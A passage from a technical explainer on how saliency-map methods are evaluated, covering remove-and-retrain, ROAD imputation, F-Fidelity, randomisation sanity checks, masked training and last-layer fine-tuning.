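Neither removing random pixels nor removing a square block uses the network or the content of the image. Yet removing a block that covers 10 percent of the image lowers accuracy after retraining more than removing 70 percent of the pixels at random. When 90 percent of a bird photograph is removed, random removal still leaves a coarse view of the whole bird, while a square block would leave only a thin frame around the edge.

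The effect seems to reverse without retraining. In Wang and Wang's experiment with random squares, small gaps disrupted an unchanged network more than large ones did. A retrained network can learn to fill in small gaps. A speckled map may therefore score well in the deletion test and poorly in ROAR partly because of the shape of its mask, regardless of which pixels it selects.

This also makes random pixels a weak baseline for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. If these methods remove whole objects, we should compare them with random masks whose pixels are just as clustered. Hooker and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

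A rough comparison suggests that mask shape doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. On Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs, removing the 10 percent of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation lowers accuracy to 38.80 percent, 21.3 points lower than removing random pixels does. On CUB-200, removing a random block of the same size lowers accuracy only 9.7 points more than removing random pixels. The location of the removed region probably accounts for some of the difference. But the data sets differ, and Song and colleagues started their CUB-200 networks from weights trained on ImageNet, so we can't measure the effect of location by subtracting one figure from the other.

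### The data processing inequality

Song and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to argue that a map can get a better ROAR score without becoming more informative about the model. According to the theorem, processing data can't add information about its source. For example, a photocopy of a photograph can't contain more information about the scene than the photograph does, whatever the contrast setting.

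Here the photograph corresponds to a saliency map $A$ and the photocopy to a processed map $\tilde A$, for example a blurred one. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the saliency method, and $X$ for the image. If the processing uses nothing but the map (and perhaps some independent random numbers), then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Song and colleagues condition the mutual information $I$ on the image because a map depends on the image as well as the model, and they want to count only the map's information about the model.

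The ROAR score depends instead on how much information about the *label* remains in the altered image, and the inequality does not limit how processing changes that amount. Song and colleagues prove with a small example that the score can improve even when processing removes all information about the model.

Each input has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are independent coin flips. The label is $X_1$. The map scores one feature 2 and the other 1, and $Z$ determines which feature gets the 2. We remove the feature with the higher score and retrain. The processing step adds the two scores, which always gives 3, and outputs 3 for the first feature and 2.9 for the second.

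| | $Z$ favours feature 1 | $Z$ favours feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Accuracy after removal and retraining (%) | 50 | 100 |
| Processed map | (3, 2.9) | (3, 2.9) |
| Accuracy after removal and retraining (%) | 50 | 50 |

The original map reveals $Z$ completely, but accuracy averages 75 percent. The processed map is always the same, so it reveals nothing about $Z$, but with it accuracy falls to 50 percent, the best possible ROAR score.

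The proof is correct, but the example is extreme. A model that relied on feature 2 would be useless, because that feature is unrelated to the label. If $Z$ stands for such a model, ROAR penalises a faithful map of a bad model, which is the same problem as with the corner squares in Decoy MNIST.

The processing step also relies on its designer knowing that the label is feature 1, even though its only input is the map. If it had output 2.9 for the first feature and 3 for the second, accuracy would have risen to 100 percent. Blurring may get better scores for a similar reason, because it builds in the assumption that the informative parts of a photograph are connected regions.

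### Blurring the maps

Song and colleagues then tested whether this happens with real photographs. Before ranking the pixels, they processed the saliency maps with either a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding three-by-three square. Both methods turn scattered high scores into small patches.

The experiments covered nine maps, including baselines, on three data sets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200), with 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels removed. This gives 81 comparisons for each kind of processing, with accuracies averaged over five trials. Blurring lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling lowered it in 74. On ROAD, a related benchmark that makes the mask harder to see, blurring lowered accuracy in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76.

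If processing made no difference, we would expect about 40 in each case. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same maps appear at three removal fractions, but the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance. The counts don't show how large the improvements were, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200.

Grad-CAM was an exception, with no clear change in either direction. It computes its scores on a coarse grid and enlarges the result to image size, so its maps are already smooth.

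An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* tested PruneGrad, which removes the units that contribute little to a prediction and then computes the gradient. PruneGrad's detailed maps did not beat Grad-CAM in ROAR, but a version that computed scores in a middle layer and enlarged the resulting maps did. The paper suggests that the grainy maps left parts of each feature visible to the retrained network, whereas the enlarged ones covered the features completely.

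Song and colleagues measured smoothness with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a three-by-three block of removed pixels has 12 borders with remaining pixels, while nine isolated removed pixels have 36. A smooth mask therefore has a low total variation.

Across the unprocessed maps, smoother masks got better ROAR scores. The masks' total variation explained 82 to 95 percent of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending on the data set and the fraction of pixels removed, so we could predict a method's score quite well from the smoothness of its masks alone.

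That correlation doesn't prove that smoothness causes the good scores. Objects are connected regions, so a map that marks them accurately will also have a smooth mask. Comparing random pixels with random blocks gives better evidence of a causal effect, because neither kind of mask contains any information about the object.

### Bias towards smooth masks, or better maps?

Blurring can make a noisy ranking more accurate, even though it can't add information about the model. Statisticians smooth noisy measurements for this reason. Suppose every pixel on an object has a true importance of 1, every background pixel has 0, and the map adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An object pixel then ranks above a background pixel 76 percent of the time. Averaging the scores over a three-by-three square around each pixel raises that figure to 98 percent for pixels well inside the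 object and the background.

The blurred map contains no more information than the original, because it is computed from the original. But ROAR uses only the ranking of the scores, and noise distorts that ranking in the original map. A processed map can therefore be a better explanation in practice without violating the data processing inequality.

Blurring can also make the map worse. If the important pixel is isolated, averaging spreads its importance over nine pixels, and the chance that the important pixel outranks a distant background pixel falls from 76 to 59 percent. So whether blurring helps depends on how the true importance is distributed, which we don't know for a real network.

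*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to think that blurring does improve gradient maps. It found that much of the fine speckle in a gradient comes from max-pooling and similar steps that shrink the image inside the network. During the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole signal to one position and nothing to its neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so at least part of the speckle does not depend on what the network learned.

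They also used the gradient to predict how small changes to the image would affect the network's output. Removing the gradient's fine detail hardly increased the prediction error. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise increased it much more. The smooth part of the gradient therefore seems to contain most of the useful information.

Their method, FORGrad, filters out fine detail. On the *unchanged* network, it improved the insertion score minus the deletion score for every gradient-based method they tried. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the amount of filtering that maximised the same score on training images. Mask shape may also have helped, since inserting a solid region creates fewer artificial edges than inserting scattered pixels.

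Both explanations are probably partly right. A few experiments could show how much each contributes:

- Blur a random ranking as well as the gradient map. Blurring can't make random scores more accurate, so any fall in retrained accuracy must come from the shape of the mask. If the gradient map gains about as much as the random one, there is no sign that its ranking improved.
- Move each mask to another part of the image, keeping its size and shape. The original mask should do more damage than the moved one if the map found a good location.
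- Compare equally smooth maps from different networks. If maps from an untrained network or one trained on another task score just as well, a good score says little about the explained model.

In 2019, a reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suggested a simpler control, grouping the scores into patches so that all methods are equally coarse. This would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show whether any method reflects the particular network.

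### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested more directly whether a map depends on the model. They changed the network, rather than removing pixels, and checked whether the map changed too. A map can't be explaining what the network has learned if it stays the same after that learning is destroyed.

In the first check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

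The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed the first check because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the ranking kept the signs of the values. The signed ranking lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

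The processed map in the two-feature example would fail these checks despite its perfect ROAR score, because it is (3, 2.9) for every model. The gradient passes the checks but does worse than random removal in ROAR, so the two tests measure different things.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods fail sanity checks because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may produce similar maps that highlight it, even if the method depends on the network.

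They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77 percent accuracy on this task. In their example maps, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, though a few example maps can't show how reliably it does.

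In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the checks to rank methods. They prove that uncorrelated noise scores almost as well as possible on a common measure of visual similarity, because two noisy maps never look alike. This may partly explain why the speckled gradient map does so well.

Binder and colleagues also point out that a *faithful* map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random weights in the later layers can't make the output depend on it. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were often strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map need not change completely.

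The randomisation checks thus tend to favour noisy maps, while ROAR favours smooth ones. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* reports that low resolution makes enlarged maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, look more alike before and after randomisation. A method that does well in both tests does so despite their opposite biases.

A method can pass both ROAR and a weight-randomisation test even if its maps tell us nothing about the model. Suppose a saliency method ignores the network and highlights a new random block each time we run it. Its maps would change when we randomised the weights, because they change on every run, and it would easily beat random pixels in ROAR. We could detect this by running it twice on the same network and image, since a map that describes the network should stay nearly the same until the network changes.

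## Can distribution shift be reduced without retraining from scratch?

The deletion test runs the network being explained on images unlike those it was trained on. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deals with the unfamiliar images by training a new network on them, so it no longer tests the original one. Researchers have tried four compromises: filling in the removed pixels more naturally, fine-tuning a copy of the network on randomly damaged images, training the original network to accept missing inputs, and retraining only its last layer.

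The table shows what each would need to compare three saliency methods at five removal fractions, with one run per setting.

| Test | Training required | Training images that need maps | Network that gets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | None | None | The original |
| ROAR | 15 full trainings | All | 15 new networks |
| ROAD (better filling-in) | None | None | The original |
| F-Fidelity (fine-tuned copy) | One fine-tuning | None | A fine-tuned copy |
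| Training with masked inputs | One training with doubled batches | None | The original, if it trained this way |
| KAFT-C and RAFT-C (last layer only) | 30 short fine-tunings of one layer | 10 percent | The original with new last layers |

### Filling in the removed pixels

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is a deletion test with a less conspicuous replacement value. Rong and colleagues designed the replacement to hide the mask, and found that it also makes the images less strange to the original network. They call it noisy linear imputation. It works as follows:

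1. Remove the chosen fraction of pixels.
2. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it to a weighted average of its eight neighbours.
3. Put in the values of the neighbours that are still there, and solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
5. Run the unchanged classifier on the result.

The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to one. The approach relies on neighbouring pixels in photographs being correlated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

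For example, suppose the left half of an image has a brightness of 0.2 and the right half 0.8. We remove two pixels in the same row, $u$ just left of the edge and $v$ just right of it. Each is a neighbour of the other, so we need both equations:

$$u = \frac{3(0.2) + v}{6} + \frac{2(0.2) + 2(0.8)}{12}, \qquad v = \frac{3(0.8) + u}{6} + \frac{2(0.2) + 2(0.8)}{12}$$

The solution is $u = 0.37$ and $v = 0.63$. The edge is softer but still there, whereas filling with middle grey would have set both pixels to 0.5. In the earlier strip of bright sky, the removed pixel would return to its old value of 0.8, apart from the noise, leaving no dark dot.

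Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods under different versions of the test and computed the correlations between the rankings. They also tried filling in the removed pixels with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: most and least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
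| CIFAR-10: with and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Food 101: most and least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Food 101: with and without retraining, most important first | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

With noisy linear imputation, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either data set, so Rong and colleagues conclude that we can skip it. Agreement between removal orders improves a lot on CIFAR-10 but disappears on Food 101, where even filling in pixels with the mean colour does better. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on Food 101 are often so close that small differences change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

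A realistic image is not necessarily a good test image. The GAN's images look the most natural and its masks are the hardest to detect, but its two removal orders give conflicting results on both data sets. The GAN also sometimes invents content, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and works poorly when most of the image is missing.

Similar rankings also don't mean that the distribution shift is gone. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 when SmoothGrad on integrated gradients selects the pixels to remove.

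| Network and replacement | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, mean colour (%) | 44.06 | 14.67 | 10.90 |
| Original network, noisy linear (%) | 67.66 | 45.63 | 24.55 |
| Retrained network, noisy linear (%) | 69.72 | 67.52 | 60.37 |

At 10 percent removal, the original network is only two points behind the retrained one. The gap grows to 22 points at 50 percent and 36 points at 90 percent. Some of it may come from features that only the retrained network learned to use, but ROAD clearly works best when most of the image is intact.

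Evaluating integrated gradients on the same machine took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD, a 99 percent reduction that comes entirely from skipping the retraining. An ordinary deletion test took 18 seconds, so filling in the pixels nearly doubled the time for the test itself.

Filling in a removed feature accurately can make the test measure how replaceable that feature is, even if we keep the original network. Suppose a linear model predicts its target perfectly, and we replace a missing feature with the best estimate from the other features. The unchanged model's squared error then equals that of a retrained model, because both depend only on the part of the feature that the others can't predict. In the earlier example with three features, $x_1$ always equals $2x_2 + x_3$, so the estimate restores it exactly and the error is zero, although the model $x_1 - x_2$ relies on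 $x_1$. This affects ROAD only partly, because it estimates pixels from their surroundings and not from the whole image.

Cai and colleagues also object to filling in pixels from their neighbours when the map uses a reference image. Such a map describes what happens when pixels change to that reference, so they think the test should use the same values.

Under ROAD on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients and its SmoothGrad version are among the four best of the eight maps, while plain guided backpropagation does badly in both removal orders. Rong and colleagues did not test the plain gradient. When they filled in the removed pixels the same way but retrained the model, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, applied to integrated gradients, both ranked below integrated gradients alone. In the 2019 experiments, these ensembles had performed best by a wide margin.

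### Fine-tuning a copy on randomly damaged images

Instead of making the damage less visible, we can get the network used to it. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random pixels missing, then use this copy to test every saliency method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the trained network and continue its training on images that have lost up to 10 percent of their pixels at random.
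2. Compute a map for each test image from the original network, and take the $s$ pixels with the highest scores.
3. Remove a random half of these pixels, but never more than 10 percent of the image, and check whether the copy still classifies it correctly.
4. Repeat the random removal 50 times, and subtract the share of correct answers from the result on the intact image (1 if correct, 0 if not).

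A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102. If the top set contains 51 pixels, the test removes 25 of them. If it contains 512, the test removes 102 of them at random. The test computes a second score by removing pixels outside the top set in the same way. A good map has a high first score and a low second one.

The limit keeps the test images within the range of damage that the copy was trained on. Zheng and colleagues checked how well this works by removing random pixels from images or random words from text.

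| Network and data | Original, intact (%) | Original, 10% removed (%) | Copy, intact (%) | Copy, 10% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.23 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 72.97 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 50.25 | 39.87 | 46.91 | 47.30 |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 82.45 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 79.24 |

The ResNet loses 31 points of accuracy before fine-tuning and almost nothing after. The recurrent network hardly needs fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring a model's accuracy under random masking, then using a simpler deletion test if the accuracy stays stable.

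Mask leakage is much less of a problem than in ROAR because the fine-tuning masks are random and unrelated to the class, so the copy can't learn to infer the label from them. The test masks do depend on the saliency map and may trace a bird's outline, but the copy hasn't been trained to associate a mask's shape with a class.

### Recovering a known order

To find out whether a test ranks maps correctly, we need maps whose true order we know. Zheng and colleagues took a map from an established method and added increasing amounts of random noise to make six versions, from clean to pure noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy.

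The table shows how well four tests recovered this order for a ResNet when they removed the most important pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
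| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is at least as good as the others in every column, but the third row, which applies the same kind of partial removal to the original network, is equally good in three of the four. Removing fewer pixels, at random within the top set, seems to account for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning makes a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and the order is still not fully correct there. All four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed the least important pixels instead.

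ROAR ranks the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse order, with noisier versions ahead of cleaner ones. Mask leakage could explain this, because a clean Grad-CAM mask removes a compact region whose position and shape may reveal the class. Zheng and colleagues also attribute the ranking to leakage, along with possible failures of the retrained networks to converge. A bias toward smooth masks can't be the cause, since noise makes the masks less smooth.

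This experiment is less demanding than it looks, because a test that measured only smoothness would also put the six versions in the right order. Adding noise to a smooth map makes it both less accurate and more speckled. Real saliency methods differ in other ways too, for instance in how they use signs or a reference image. Zheng and colleagues did not rank the base estimators against each other on images, so we don't know where the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation would place. The 10 percent limit may also hide differences between them, because they were still close together at that fraction in the 2019 ImageNet results.

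F-Fidelity can also roughly estimate how many pixels matter. Once the limit on removals applies, enlarging the top set spreads the same number of removed pixels over a larger area. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the score starts to fall when the set includes less important ones. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised classifier for which pixels fall into distinct levels of importance.

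The fine-tuned copy is not quite the network we wanted to explain. For the ResNet, its accuracy on intact images is close to the original's, but two equally accurate networks can rely on different pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that masking more pixels during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions. Fine-tuning can also take a long time. They used the same settings as in the original training, which lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) for the ResNet. The method saves computation because the fine-tuning is done only once for all saliency methods and removal fractions.

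### Training the network to accept missing inputs

If the network learns to handle missing inputs before anyone explains its predictions, no separate copy is needed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposes this for text classifiers.

Some researchers argue that the cause of the drop in a deletion test is clear. The test replaces some features of one particular model's input and that model's prediction changes, so the replacement caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might react differently, but it would be a different model.

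Hase and colleagues are concerned with what determines a model's reaction to removed features. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we "remove" a word by replacing it with a special mask token. The model never saw this token while training on the task, so its prediction for the token depends largely on the random starting weights and other choices made before training. People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call an explanation that depends on these other factors "socially misaligned".

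One remedy, Counterfactual Training, doubles every training batch by adding a copy of each text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but raises accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues then compared ways of finding important tokens by their comprehensiveness, which is how much confidence the model loses, in percentage points, when the selected tokens are deleted. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text.

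| Method | SNLI, standard training | SNLI, masked training | BoolQ, standard training | BoolQ, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 34.01 | 43.22 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| LIME | 82.18 | 75.34 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Random search | 87.36 | 84.63 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Parallel local search | 87.95 | 86.18 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Integrated gradients scores far below LIME, and Hase and colleagues report that the plain gradient does much worse than the other methods. Random search tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. Because it optimises the score that the test measures, it is not a random baseline, and the table doesn't show that integrated gradients is worse than random removal.

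Most scores are lower after masked training. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to zero or one with inputs it has never seen. I think the new model may also use more of the text. In the fire engine example, a classifier that often trains without red pixels may learn to recognise ladders as well as paint. Removing the paint then does less damage, both because the classifier is used to missing pixels and because it can also recognise the ladders.

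So the same model can be both explained and tested, but only if it is trained this way. An engineer with a classifier already in use would have to replace it, and the explanation would then describe the new classifier rather than the original.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this kind of training into a condition of faithfulness. Their definition has two parts. Under "agreement", the scores must predict the effect of changing the input to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

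$$\lvert \Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y \rvert \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the model's score for output $y$, and $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the change the explanation predicts. "Validity" requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

The language model Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct masked tokens, and the share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so masked tokens are a normal part of its input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* had used masking during fine-tuning, and the 2026 work on Steerling-8B uses it throughout training. The 2026 work does not rank gradient-based saliency maps of photographs.

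By this definition, a deletion test with grey pixels on an ordinary ResNet-50 is invalid for any saliency map. That seems right if we want to know what evidence the network learned to use. But to learn how a deployed classifier will react to dirt on the camera lens, we need to measure its response to unfamiliar pixels.

Valid scores for individual tokens may still fail to predict the effect of masking several tokens together. Steerling-8B scores a token by masking it and measuring the change in the output, so the score is correct by construction for that one token. But if a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", masking either word alone may change nothing, even though masking both reverses the prediction.

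### Retraining only the last layer

Cai and colleagues retrain only the final classification layer and freeze all earlier layers. They reason that the earlier layers extract features from the image and the last layer turns those features into a decision. If a map preserves the pixels that matter, the old features should still be usable after a small adjustment to the last layer.

The main test, KAFT-C, keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores and fine-tunes the last layer on the altered images. Its counterpart, |RAFT-C|, removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, so that informative pixels with negative scores don't stay in the image. Both tests run with 10 to 90 percent of the pixels removed, and the result is the area between the two accuracy curves. A large positive area means the pixels the map ranks highest are much more useful than those it ranks lowest.

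They used this score to compare six methods on two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T (a vision transformer).

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

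Integrated gradients easily beats the plain gradient on the ResNet-50, though it has an advantage because its reference matches the value used to replace removed pixels. On the Swin-T, integrated gradients barely separates useful pixels from useless ones, and the plain gradient ranks them slightly the wrong way round. Smoothed integrated gradients, which adds noise along the path from the reference to the image, scores about 30 on both networks. Cai and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation.

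They suggest that the noise helps by averaging over many paths, so that opposing contributions stop cancelling out. Their example, $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, doesn't support this, because if symmetric noise shifts the points on the path, the derivative $2(x_1 - x_2)$ is positive as often as negative and still averages to zero. Noisy gradients may be a larger part of the problem on the Swin-T, where SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient by more than 19 points without using a reference.

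The claimed 100-fold speed-up is calculated from the amount of training, not from measured running times. KAFT-C uses 10 percent of the training images for 10 percent of the epochs, so the network processes one hundredth as many images. Computing the saliency maps takes additional time. On CIFAR-10, full retraining needs maps for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, while KAFT-C needs them for 5,000 and 10,000, so the number of maps falls only fourfold.

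This hardly matters for a map that takes little compute, but SmoothGrad on integrated gradients takes 375 gradient computations per image in the version that Hooker and colleagues used. Suppose full training takes 100 epochs and we test nine fractions. Retraining then requires 45 million training steps on single images, plus 22.5 million gradient computations for the maps. KAFT-C requires 0.45 million training steps and 5.6 million gradient computations. If each training step takes as much compute as each gradient computation, KAFT-C reduces the total by a factor of about 11.

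Freezing most of the network and retraining only the last layer keeps the test close to the original model. But the frozen layers still process images unlike those they were trained on, and the last layer can adjust only to their outputs.

### Which failures remain

Only ROAR trains the whole network on a map's masks, so every layer can learn what the masks reveal about the label. Fine-tuning only the last layer limits this, but that layer could still learn to use a mask's outline if the frozen layers happen to detect it. The other remedies never train on a map's masks.

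None of the four methods was designed to remove the advantage of smooth masks. Blurring the maps improved their scores under ROAD almost as consistently as under ROAR. For the others, one could compare each map with equally clustered random masks, and include solid blocks among the random masks used during training.

| Remedy | Unfamiliar inputs | Changed model | Mask leakage | Bias toward smooth masks | Base estimators |
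|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD | Much reduced at 10% removal, less so at higher fractions | None | Avoided, since no network trains on the masks | Remains | Integrated gradients does well, guided backpropagation badly |
| F-Fidelity | Nearly removed for a ResNet, up to 10% removal | Fine-tuned copy | Largely avoided by random training masks | Not tested separately | Not ranked on images |
| Training with masked inputs | Much reduced for text | None, but an existing model must be replaced | Largely avoided by random training masks | Not tested | Integrated gradients is far below LIME on text, and the gradient does worse still |
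| KAFT-C and RAFT-C | Remain for the frozen layers | New last layer | Possible through the last layer | Not tested | Integrated gradients beats the gradient, but scores near zero on Swin-T |
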